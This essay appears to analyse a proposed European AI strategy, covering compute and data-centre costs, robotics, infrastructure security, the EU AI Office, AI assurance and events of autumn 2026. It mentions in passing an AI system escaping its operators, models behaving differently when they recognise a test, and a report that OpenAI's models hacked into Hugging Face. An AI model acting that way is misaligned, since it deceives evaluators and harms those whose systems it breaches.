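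An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get around 40 percent of this in practice. The 25,000 H100s that a medium-sized gigafactory must have in its first phase could therefore perform 10^26 operations, enough to train a frontier-class model, in about four months. If Europe could train such a model in one of the smaller gigafactories it is already planning, then it has none mainly because it lacks the methods and the people who know them, not because it lacks the hardware for training.

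The objection is strong against the belief that data centres alone will produce European frontier models, but weaker against the plan, which is mainly for Europe to host and use foreign models. Developers also use far more computing power on experiments and serving customers than on the final training run. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

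Better algorithms also don't necessarily reduce the need for hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If people wanted only today's AI, the world would soon have far too many data centres. So far, people have used these gains to run better models for longer, on more tasks. Nobody knows if this will continue until 2030. If it doesn't, every country will need less capacity, and 15 percent of a smaller total will cost Europe less. This is another reason to prefer the 15 percent share to the 45 gigawatts.

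### Uncertain demand and the fall in AI shares

Data centres need customers, and Europe has few of the largest ones. The think tank interface describes two business models for big clusters of AI chips. The operator either signs up one anchor customer, often a frontier AI developer, or rents out capacity to many smaller ones. The first model works in the United States because most frontier developers are there. In Europe demand is "far less certain", and interface warns policymakers to be realistic. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) therefore bases its plans for the gigafactories on demand scenarios, whereas politicians tend to start from the number of chips.

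The compute-for-access deals would bring in foreign developers, who could fill this gap. Mistral's advance sale of one gigawatt shows that some European companies will also commit money early. But one gigawatt is far less than 45, and a deal with a foreign developer makes the data centre's income depend on how well that company does.

Those fortunes looked less certain in the autumn of 2026. The main index of American chip shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending.

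A fall in share prices matters to a plan that needs foreign investors, because they become more careful and may drop their foreign projects first. It doesn't prove that the data centres are useless, and prices had risen enormously before. A long slump could also help Europe, because American companies would build less, land and equipment would get cheaper, and the 15 percent would be easier to reach. After the telecoms crash of 2000, later users got cheap fibre-optic cables that the original investors had paid for. Cheap sites and transformers would be more useful to Europe than old processors, because chips age much faster than cables.

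Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx (2026), of the German think tank Dezernat Zukunft, argue in *Europe's AI Strategy* that the entire emphasis is wrong. They think a lasting cut-off is the wrong scenario to worry about, because American AI companies depend on the European market. They want Europe to concentrate on getting its firms to use AI, and on the hardware supply chain, where it is strong. The June order is a good counterexample to the first point, because Washington made the decision and Anthropic's interest in European customers didn't prevent it. The second point is harder to answer, because if firms barely use AI, 45 gigawatts of data centres will mostly serve customers elsewhere.

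### Electricity bills and local opposition

Electricity is a small share of an AI data centre's costs, although high electricity prices are a common reason to doubt that Europe should build them at all. At the average wholesale price of about 83 euros per megawatt-hour that ECFR gives for 2025, electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre running at 80 percent would cost just under 600 million euros a year. Writing off the 29 billion euros of investment over five years costs 5.8 billion a year, about ten times as much. Doubling the electricity price would therefore raise the data centre's total costs by only around a tenth. This is why developers care more about how soon they get power than about its price.

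The AI boom could add as much electricity demand as Spain uses, according to Euronews' *Could Europe’s AI boom drive up your energy bills?* (2026). When demand rises faster than supply, more expensive power stations have to run, and they set the wholesale price for everyone. But a large new customer can also push household bills down by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Whether bills rise depends on how fast new generation arrives and how much of the grid expansion data centres pay for.

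The environmental group Beyond Fossil Fuels objects in *Big tech/big threat* (2026) that nobody has comprehensively assessed what the Commission's own, smaller expansion would cost or who would pay. It also questions the forecasts behind the Commission's plan to triple capacity. The group campaigns against fossil fuels and so has an interest in the answer, but it is reasonable to want such an assessment before spending 1.3 trillion euros. Euronews' *EU-Plan* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Commission is planning for more data centres without binding sustainability conditions.

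Skipping such conditions might speed up the paperwork but delay construction. In 2022 Meta gave up a plan for a very large data centre in Zeewolde, a small Dutch town, after local voters and national politicians turned against it. The old argument for accepting a big industrial site was jobs, but Kapoor notes that data centres bring very few. A town needs another reason to accept one, such as a share of the tax revenue, cheap heating from the servers' waste heat or a new power line that it can also use.

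The paper leaves out AI's environmental effects, so it is weak against this objection. The best answer is probably that Europeans will use AI anyway, and that the data centres would otherwise run on American gas or Chinese coal. This is a fair point about emissions, but it won't do much to persuade people who live near the data centres.

### Robotics

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* examines robotics at length. This makes sense because Europe is late in data centres but still has many factories and companies that build factory machinery.

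Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. A welding robot in a car factory is very precise, but it can't pick up an unfamiliar part left in the wrong place. A general-purpose robot would use an AI model to turn camera images of the part and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Developers trained language models on text from the internet, but there is no comparable supply of data on how to grip a slippery bolt, so someone has to collect it from real machines.

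This may give companies with many robots at work an advantage. ADRA (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics, writes of "closing the data-AI-hardware loop". Robots produce data while they work, developers use it to train a better model, and the improved robots sell better and so produce more data. A country that starts this process early could be hard to catch up with, much like the leading AI companies today.

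The European Commission describes Europe as leading the "global robotics revolution", with over 90,000 industrial robots installed in 2023 and more than 400 producers of service robots, which work outside factories in places such as hospitals and farms. According to the International Federation of Robotics, companies installed about 541,000 industrial robots worldwide that year. Europe accounted for around 17 percent of them and China for more than half, about 276,000. China also had 470 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, compared with 429 in Germany. In 2024 Europe's installations fell to about 85,000 and China's rose to 295,000.

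Europe is an important robotics region but not the leading one, and if data from working robots decides the contest, China has the advantage because it has more of it. Europe's data also belongs to thousands of firms, many of which regard their production methods as trade secrets. They would need a good reason to share it, such as a cheaper robot or a stake in the resulting model.

In *Europe Is Falling Behind in General-Purpose Robotics* (2026), Pavlo Zvenyhorodskyi of the Carnegie Endowment says he thinks Europe is already behind in general-purpose robots but has an edge in hardware. He recommends keeping that edge and making it easier to produce complete AI-controlled robots in Europe. The second recommendation matters because the company that sells the finished robot usually gets the customer and the data. A European firm that only makes the gears or sensors would earn money on each robot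 but learn little from it.

Foreign ownership is an issue here too. The Chinese company Midea has owned KUKA, Germany's best-known robot maker, since 2017. ABB of Switzerland, one of the world's largest robot makers, agreed in October 2025 to sell its robotics business to SoftBank of Japan for about 5.4 billion dollars. European investors could have bought the business for that sum, which is less than a fifth of Schnitzer's price for one gigawatt of data centre capacity and a tiny fraction of the 1.3 trillion euros.

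Robotics would need much less electricity than the data centre plan, and voters would see its benefits more easily, especially where firms can't find enough workers. But the loop only starts when factories buy the robots and let them learn on the production line. Many likely customers are medium-sized family firms that replace their machines every 15 or 20 years, and the paper leaves to others the question of how to help firms adopt AI.

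## Protecting infrastructure and building public expertise in AI

A factory that connects its robots to an AI model gives attackers another way into its systems. Safety is the third pillar of *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, and three of the plan's five priorities concern it: hardening critical infrastructure, bringing AI expertise and technology into the EU's institutions, and making Europe the market leader in AI assurance.

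The case for these measures depends less on forecasts than the case for the data centres does. Nič points out that more experts in public administration and better protection against cyberattacks would be useful even if transformative AI didn't arrive. Someone who doubts the 45-gigawatt figure could therefore still accept most of this pillar.

### What hardening means for a power grid or a hospital

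manage it reports that the authors want the EU's institutions and the member states to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control. Hardening helps mainly against cyberattacks. It also helps to some extent against an AI system that escapes its operators, because such a system has to get past the same defences as a human hacker. It does almost nothing against an engineered virus, which calls for other measures, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA and looking for early signs of an outbreak in sewage.

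To protect against cyberattacks, a grid operator first separates the systems that control its switches from its office network. It then restricts who can log in from outside, keeps spare equipment and practises running the substations by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within six hours, largely by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand.

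A hospital has a harder time keeping its equipment up to date, because the manufacturer of a scanner, for example, has to supply any software update and confirm that the machine still works safely. The hospital can put old devices on a separate network, keep copies of patient records offline and train staff to work on paper for a few days. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England, although Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw two months earlier.

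Both also need to notice an intruder quickly. AIT (2026), the Austrian Institute of Technology, describes systems that monitor network traffic, the behaviour of computers and the physical processes behind the data, and raise an alarm when something unusual happens. Their main weakness is false alarms. If a system checks a million events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get 1,000 false alarms and will probably miss the real one.

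EU cybersecurity law already covers 18 sectors. The European Commission (2026) lists 11 as highly critical, including energy, health and drinking water, and the other seven as critical, including food and chemicals. The Commission's July plan on AI and cybersecurity adds a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors can try out AI tools, according to Security Delta's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* explains that the plan also gave the cybersecurity agency ENISA until the end of September to issue guidance on defending against AI. A national grid company can make good use of the platform and the guidance, but a town waterworks with one IT employee needs someone from outside to do the work.

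### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI helps people find software flaws faster, but it also lets attackers work faster, at larger scale and with less expertise, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, but nobody can reliably predict which ones.

A software flaw remains dangerous until someone finds and reports it, the maker writes a fix, and everyone who uses the software installs it. AI speeds up the search for flaws, but how soon a fix follows depends on the maker. A company like Microsoft has large teams for this and publishes fixes every month. Many other programs, including some that companies everywhere rely on, have only a few volunteers maintaining them.

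If researchers use AI tools to report flaws faster than these volunteers can fix them, the known flaws pile up. An attacker with a similar tool may find the same flaws before they are fixed.

The third step is the one that failed in 2017, and AI makes a failure there more dangerous. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI helps them do this faster. An operator that installs updates every three months was already at risk and is now at greater risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends deploying AI-powered cyber defence across critical infrastructure immediately. That makes sense, but the flaws it finds still have to be repaired, so Europe should also pay people to write and install fixes.

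### The AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. When the Commission announced the office's structure in May 2024, Vestager, then a commissioner, said it would evaluate and test such models with developers and scientists, according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported plans for more than 140 staff.

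Two years later the office had more than 140 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, told a member of the European Parliament that over 40 of them worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office has therefore reached the size the Commission planned before models like Mythos existed.

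The closest comparison is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models but doesn't regulate them. Its figures below are from 2025.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit | More than 100 technical staff |
| Advertised pay | $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax | £65,000 to £145,000 before tax |
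| Access to models | A legal right since August 2026 | By agreement with the developers |
| When it can test | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | Often before release |
| Penalties | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model | None |

Britain has at least twice as many specialists, with about a sixth of the EU's population, and spends around 66 million pounds a year on the institute. The Commission relies partly on outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about nine million euros to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

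Pay doesn't explain the difference. The EU salaries come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which appeared before Virkkunen's reply, when the office still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. An employee at the top of the British scale keeps about 89,000 pounds after tax, or roughly 118,000 dollars, so the two employers pay similar amounts. Both pay far less than the leading AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn seven figures. The Commission is also at a disadvantage because it normally hires only EU citizens, though it did recruit one early member of the safety unit from the British institute.

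On paper the AI Office is far more powerful than the British institute. It can demand information and access to a model, and fine a developer up to three percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Nič puts the current combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of about 100 billion dollars a year. If their sales for a full year reached that level, the maximum fines for the two would total about three billion dollars. The British institute depends on the developers' goodwill and could lose its access if it published findings they disliked.

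In practice the institute has had earlier access. It tested a version of Mythos in spring 2026, before the AI Office's powers took effect. Even with those powers, the office would have had trouble, because a legal right to test products on the market doesn't help much with a model its developer keeps off the market.

Hiring more staff would cost very little compared with the rest of the plan. If a specialist costs 200,000 euros a year including equipment and overheads, 100 more would cost 20 million euros a year. At Schnitzer's price of about 29 billion euros per gigawatt, the same sum would pay for two thirds of a megawatt of data centre capacity.

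The warning also calls for AI in the institutions themselves, so that officials can use it. Money for licences is a small part of the problem. Oliver Falck of the ifo Institute says in its *Deutschland schlecht auf KI-Boom vorbereitet* (2026) that Germany's public administration is not digitised enough. An office that still keeps its files on paper will gain little from even the best AI model until it scans them.

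### AI assurance as an industry

AI assurance includes specialists who attack a developer's model before release (red-teaming), software that monitors a bank's AI systems for errors and leaks, outside bodies that certify a hospital's diagnostic tool, and inspectors who check an AI product before an insurer covers it. The Austrian trade paper medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026) describes the field as testing and security technology, so the field includes software and equipment as well as inspectors.

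The market for AI assurance is still small. In 2024 the British government counted 524 companies selling it in Britain, only 84 of them specialists, and estimated that they added about one billion pounds a year to the economy. It thought this could exceed 6.5 billion pounds by 2035. If the EU had an industry of the same relative size by then, it would add roughly 40 billion euros a year, or about 0.2 percent of the EU's current output. That would be welcome, but it is a small return next to the 1.3 trillion euros for data centres. The British forecast also comes from a government that wants to promote the sector.

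Europe has a good starting position. Several of the world's largest testing and certification companies are European, including Bureau Veritas in France, SGS in Switzerland and the German TÜV companies. They know how to inspect lifts, boilers and medical devices, and customers abroad trust their certificates. However, unlike lifts, AI models change after inspection because developers update them every few months, and a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Testing frontier models requires skills closer to those of AI companies than to those of lift inspectors.

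EU rules create limited demand for outside assessment of AI. The AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. It requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The EU has postponed these duties to 2027 and 2028. Under the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should use independent testers in many cases, but only a handful of companies make such models.

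Governments could create more demand for independent testing by refusing to buy untested AI systems for hospitals or ministries. This would reach many suppliers and wouldn't need a new EU law.

Companies usually pay for their own certification inspections, so an inspector who is too strict may lose customers. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while it held a European safety certificate. TÜV Rheinland, which had certified its quality system, did not discover the fraud. If Europe wants to sell trust in AI, it will need rules on who chooses and pays the testers.

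### Whether a faster build-up makes AI more dangerous

Assurance fits well with the first pillar, since European testers need access to models to examine them. Cyber defence also needs the best models, as the Mythos delay showed. The second pillar is harder to reconcile with safety, because the paper warns about dangerous AI while proposing to help build 45 gigawatts of data centres that could train and run more of it.

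How much this adds to the danger depends on what limits the growth of AI. If the limit is chips, a data centre in Spain uses chips that would otherwise have gone to Texas, and the world's total computing power barely changes. If the limit is sites and power, European sites let companies build more than they otherwise could. The compute-for-access bargain depends on companies urgently needing sites, so its supporters can't easily claim that it would leave the total unchanged.

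As a rough upper limit, the plan would let the world reach its 2030 AI computing capacity about four months earlier. This assumes that the world has 320 gigawatts in 2030 with the plan, and that none of Europe's extra 45 gigawatts would otherwise exist. The world would then have 275 gigawatts without the plan, so the plan adds about 16 percent, or roughly four months of growth at the 52 percent annual rate that the 320-gigawatt total implies. The real effect is probably much smaller, because companies would build part of the 45 gigawatts elsewhere. Four months could matter in a very fast race, but most of the danger would come from what happens outside Europe.

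The usual reply to the objection is that a region without its own capacity has no say over safety. This is partly true, since a country that hosts an expensive data centre can make safety tests a condition of the permit, which gives it leverage that other countries lack. But the British institute got early access to Mythos through its specialists and good relations, even though Britain has only a small share of the world's computing capacity. For the narrower aim of testing models before release, expertise seems to have worked better than computing capacity. Britain is also a close ally of the United States, so the EU might not get the same treatment with similar staff.

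Europe could test a model and still lack the power to stop it. For that it would need agreements with Washington and Beijing, or control over something the developers can't do without. Clemens Fuest, the ifo Institute's president and a member of the strategy's Senior Expert Council, thinks slowing AI development would be right but is hardly feasible, according to *Ifo-Präsident hält KI-Verlangsamung für kaum umsetzbar* (2026). Someone who holds that view can consistently worry about AI and still prepare for more of it. Someone who considers a slowdown feasible has a good reason to put less effort into building and more into negotiating a slowdown.

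The data centres also strain the power grid that the third pillar is supposed to protect. In July 2024 a power line fault in Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup supply at once, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the voltage stable. The grid of continental Europe keeps reserves for a sudden imbalance of 3,000 megawatts, and a few very large data centres close together could exceed that if they disconnected at the same time. Grid companies can require new data centres to stay connected through short faults, which is much easier to arrange before construction than afterwards.

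The AI Office also has conflicting roles. It polices the most capable models, but the European Commission also tasks it with encouraging trustworthy AI to make the EU more competitive. In 1974, the US Congress split up the commission that both promoted and regulated nuclear power because the two jobs conflicted. The EU could at least keep the safety unit's budget and reports separate from the office's industrial work.

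### The ifo estimate on rules and growth

Companies often argue that stricter rules would reduce Europe's growth. In October 2026, a new estimate supported this argument. Germany could lose 155 billion euros a year in possible gains from AI by 2034, according to the estimate described in Radar Digital's *Germany may lose €155 billion with AI restrictions, ifo says* (2026). The headline of Dow Jones' *Ifo* (2026), a German newswire report, attributed the loss to stricter AI regulation in general.

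Implement Consulting Group's study with the ifo Institute modelled only limits on the data that developers may use to train AI. It didn't cover safety tests, the AI Office's powers or any of the measures in the third pillar. The Commission has been reviewing the EU's Copyright Directive since May 2026, and the study argues for keeping an exception that lets companies analyse texts and other data for commercial purposes.

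The calculation begins with the gains from generative AI if the EU doesn't tighten its data rules. These total 440 billion euros a year: 330 billion from widespread use of AI, 65 billion from more productive research and 45 billion from developing AI in Germany. The model then subtracts four losses.

| Cause of the loss | Billion euros a year |
|---|---|
| Less capable AI models | 75 |
| Slower adoption by companies | 45 |
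| Less research potential | 25 |
| Less AI development | 10 |
| Total | 155 |

The total is about 35 percent of the possible gains, so it depends heavily on the estimate of those gains, which is roughly a tenth of Germany's present annual output. If AI brought only a tenth of the expected gains, the same 35 percent would be about 15 billion euros. Acemoglu's much lower estimates of AI's effect on productivity would suggest a smaller total.

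The largest loss comes from weaker models. The largest European collection of copyright-free data has two to three trillion tokens, the small units of text that language models process, while advanced systems train on 15 to 36 trillion. Developers could close part of this gap by paying for licences. The loss also depends on whether the limits would apply to models trained outside Europe. If German firms could still use the best American models, much of the 75 billion loss would disappear. If the limits covered those models too, their developers might withhold them from Europe, and the loss could be larger.

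Google and CCIA Europe, the trade association that opposed the Commission's cloud rules, commissioned the study, and both would benefit from looser data rules. Their interest may have influenced which question the researchers asked, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) acknowledges more openly that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners, so any rule divides gains and losses between them and the AI industry. Some of what AI companies lose under stricter rules would go to writers, publishers and musicians. Biga thinks the current EU rule, which lets developers use material unless its owner objects, is balanced.

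An estimate for safety rules would have to compare the cost of tests and delayed releases with the damage from attacks and accidents that the rules prevent. The costs can be measured, as GovAI's count of delayed releases shows. The prevented damage is much harder to measure because it depends on rare disasters, but an estimate that leaves it out will always make a safety rule look like a loss.

Less than three weeks after the 155 billion figure appeared, the ifo Institut published another study, done for the Munich chamber of commerce, on why Germany is badly prepared for the AI boom. Falck cited a high-tech sector that is still too small, an administration with too little digital technology and an education system that adapts too slowly. Loosening the rules on training data might help the high-tech sector a little, but it would not improve the administration or the education system.

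## What governments and others said and did from September to December 2026

The strategy came out during a separate debate about whether AI development should slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower development over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, with backing from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. By Monday morning, European politicians had received both that appeal and the strategy's call for Europe to move faster.

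The two are easier to reconcile than they seem. If the most capable models improved more slowly, Europe could still build data centres, negotiate access to models and protect its power grids, and it would have a better chance of finishing in time. The two conflict mainly over the 45 gigawatts of new data centres, which would give developers more hardware for faster development.

### European answers to the slowdown call

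A spokesman for Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the news agency AFP that the ministry was critical of stopping AI development in Europe and did not consider it workable, according to trend.at. Amodei had asked for a slowdown, not a stop in Europe alone, which would hurt Mistral and a few other European companies but barely slow AI. The spokesman did not say whether Germany would support a slowdown that American and Chinese developers also had to accept.

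In *Ifo-Präsident hält KI-Verlangsamung für kaum umsetzbar*, Clemens Fuest came closer to the actual question by calling a slowdown right but hardly feasible. If governments adopt this view, it becomes partly self-fulfilling. Each country will slow down only if it believes others might too, and every official who calls the idea unrealistic gives other countries a reason not to try. Fuest may still be right, given how much money now depends on AI.

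Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, made a pledge about curbing AI. Members of the European Parliament gave it a mixed response, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe.

That objection is strong but incomplete, because the AI Office's power to restrict or withdraw a model also covers foreign developers. The power affects what a company sells in Europe, though not what it trains in California. But each use of it would take a model away from Europeans, which the strategy's guaranteed access is supposed to prevent. The threat would work best on a company that badly wants European customers, and much less well on one with too few chips to serve everyone, because that company could sell the same capacity elsewhere.

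### Few direct replies to the strategy

Few public replies to the strategy itself appear to exist. Newspapers and broadcasters in several countries covered it on the first day, but the German ministry's comment was about the slowdown, and no detailed reply from the Commission, a national government or a large party seems to be widely known. Critics mostly wrote about related texts, as Caffarra did when she attacked the Europe2031 scenario and Anton Leicht's essays. Nič's Czech essay is one of the few pieces to discuss the strategy in detail.

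There are ordinary reasons for this silence. Nobody has to answer an unofficial plan, and the recommendations concern so many authorities that no single office is the obvious one to reply. People may also have read the plan without replying. The website of *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* invites readers to request a briefing, and a plan like this can influence officials without anyone mentioning it in public.

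It is therefore hard to tell which later events the strategy helped to bring about, but the dates rule out some. The two main official events of November, the leaders' meeting and the envoy's report, were on the way before the strategy was published. On 2 September, twelve days before publication, the French and Dutch governments said in a joint text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026), that they looked forward to "the upcoming dedicated European Council on AI" and to talks with the EU's special envoy for industrial AI. They also wanted to "double down" on European action on frontier AI, covering both the development of models and access to them, so at least two governments were already interested in the strategy's central subject.

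### The OECD chief's appeal

A week after the strategy, Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, wrote in Euronews' *Europe cannot afford to miss AI transformation* (2026) that AI could raise productivity, wages and living standards, but only if Europe moved quickly to support its adoption. The headline also refers to a "fiscal dividend". The usual reasoning is that higher productivity raises incomes, which brings in more tax without higher rates.

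Cormann and the strategy both call for Europe to hurry, but he wants firms and public offices to use AI, a subject the strategy leaves out. His advice suits a government that doubts transformative AI will arrive by 2030, since better use of today's systems is useful whether or not that happens. It offers little to a government worried about losing access to those systems.

### The54 and its five priorities

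On 15 October The54 published its open letter to the 27 heads of state and government, von der Leyen and António Costa, the president of the European Council. The name stands for 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, although the letter was written on behalf of 59 people. The signatories include two members of the strategy's council, Aghion and Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the chief executive of ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, also signed.

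The letter has five priorities:

- **Simpler rules.** A company should be able to register once and operate under one set of rules across the EU, in what Brussels calls a "28th regime" alongside the 27 national ones. Governments should also treat employee stock options alike.
- **Growth of European companies.** Pension funds and insurers should put money into growing firms, governments should be early customers, and developers should have better access to data.
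- **Money for AI.** The next EU budget should contain a dedicated sum for AI, large enough to attract several times as much private investment.
- **Flagship research institutions.** These should have joint, lasting funding from the EU and its members and follow models such as the ELLIS Institutes, a group of European AI research centres.
- **A strategy to compete.** Europe should do more than regulate technologies that others invent.

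The letter calls for an AI budget "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing". The Commission has proposed about 409 billion euros over seven years for the European Competitiveness Fund and the research programme together. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest about 545 billion euros in 2026 alone. Even if the EU spent all of that seven-year funding on AI, it would fall short of one year of the companies' investment. Private investors would have to provide most of the money, and there is no guarantee that they will.

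The54's request that the EU direct its existing IT budgets towards European AI providers is in tension with the strategy. For translating documents or sorting applications, a European product may be nearly as good as the best American one, and buying it would help a young company. For defending the EU's own networks, the difference could matter a lot. Aghion and Osika can support both documents without contradiction, since the strategy doesn't commit its contributors to every line. But a Commission official who wanted to follow both would have to decide case by case.

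### The Paris Call of 9 November

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the signatories promised to have AI tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

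The promise of alerts is probably the more useful half. After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July, other developers and governments had good reason to want details quickly. Sending an alert is much less of a burden on a company than delaying a release, so it has less reason to break the promise. The testing promise applies only "where appropriate", which lets each company decide when outsiders may test. That creates little reliable business for the European testing industry hoped for in the strategy.

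### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

On 13 November, the 27 EU leaders met in Dublin. The meeting, which Costa had announced on 3 November, aimed to strengthen Europe's "competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). It was the leaders' first dedicated strategic discussion of AI, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

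EU leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, on Europe's position in AI, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of deep learning, on safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the wider effects on society. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) also describes the discussion as covering both industry and risk. Neither guest was an obvious advocate for the strategy's main proposal, negotiated access to foreign systems, since Mensch sells the European alternative to American models and Hinton is best known for warning about the technology in general.

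Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Costa said afterwards he wanted Europe to adopt AI faster, reduce critical dependencies and raise more public and private investment, and that the next EU budget would play a decisive role. It also reports that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called for faster decisions and said European AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers in Europe.

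Von der Leyen said Europe needs to invest 500 billion euros or more in its technological sovereignty, and promised an ambitious financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting. Her figure is less than two fifths of the 1.3 trillion that Monika Schnitzer wants for data centres alone. Little of the 500 billion may be new, because the three sums attached to the June package on technological sovereignty already add up to 420 billion, mostly in hoped-for private money. The figure remains an estimate of need because the governments have not yet agreed on the public share.

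The leaders agreed that day on a European team for the Ukraine peace negotiations. On AI, they agreed only to return to the subject in February 2027, after the year in which action should have begun according to the strategy. Costa said AI would be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit in 2027.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, wrote that the EU's largest AI project, the gigafactory plan, was stalling at the time of the meeting. National budget procedures had caused the latest delay eight days earlier. A summit could in principle help with this, since the leaders attending run those national governments.

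### Aghion on creative destruction

Three days after Dublin, Aghion gave the leaders more specific advice. He urged the EU to encourage new entrants to the AI market, ease its restrictions on state aid and better protect workers from technological disruption, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026).

The first and third follow from Aghion's research. If old firms can keep new ones out, there will be little creation to offset the destruction people fear. Workers will accept losing a job more readily if they have an income and training until the next one. He has long praised Denmark, where firms can dismiss people fairly easily but the unemployed get generous support.

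The advice on state aid is more controversial. EU rules limit national subsidies so that rich countries can't outbid poor ones for the same factory. Looser rules would help Germany or France support data centres quickly, but Bulgaria couldn't match them. In January 2023 Vestager, who then enforced these rules, told finance ministers that Germany and France accounted for 77 percent of the crisis aid the Commission had approved since the previous March. A joint European fund would avoid much of this imbalance, but it would take longer because it needs agreement on the EU budget.

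### The envoy's report of 30 November

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented his recommendations in Brussels alongside von der Leyen. Snabe is a Danish manager who used to co-lead the software company SAP and has chaired the supervisory board of Siemens. He has direct experience of industrial companies, but both firms would gain if European factories bought more AI.

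His plan contains ten interventions up to 2030, six priority sectors and proposals to reform taxes and the welfare state (Gaveas, *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, HuffPost Greece, 2026). Its main idea is that Europe should lead in transforming the industries where AI has the greatest potential, according to *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (EUbusiness, 2026).

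Snabe starts from what European companies already do well and asks how AI can change it, whereas the strategy starts from what Europe lacks. The two approaches fit together reasonably well in robotics, where Europe has both the customers and many of the manufacturers. Elsewhere they compete for money, because a billion euros spent on helping machine builders use AI can't also pay for a data centre.

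The tax and welfare proposals deserve more attention than such proposals would normally get in an industrial plan. Taxes and social contributions on work make up about half of the EU's tax revenue. If AI moved a large part of income from wages to profits, governments would lose revenue just as more people needed support. Reform will be slow, though, because all 27 governments must agree to EU tax laws and welfare is mostly a national matter. An envoy can only recommend, so each of the ten interventions still needs an institution or government to adopt it.

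### The Paris summit of 2 December

The clearest step of the autumn came two days later in Paris, at the Tech Creators Summit, which Macron had planned to host with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) together with the Commission. It will be a non-profit research laboratory that publishes its work openly. The French president's office describes the terms in the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026):

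- More than one billion euros to start with.
- 800 million euros over five years from private partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology arm.
- 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years, which the participating countries are planning to provide from public computers.

With AMD among the partners, even this "sovereign" laboratory begins with American help.

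The 100 million hours of chip time equal about 11,400 chips running without a break for a year, less than half the minimum for the first phase of a medium-sized gigafactory. If they were H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, they could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in that year. That is enough to train one frontier-class model, with less than a third left for experiments, which take up a far larger share of computing power at the leading companies. Newer chips would perform several times more operations per hour, but EFAI still can't match those companies by copying their methods.

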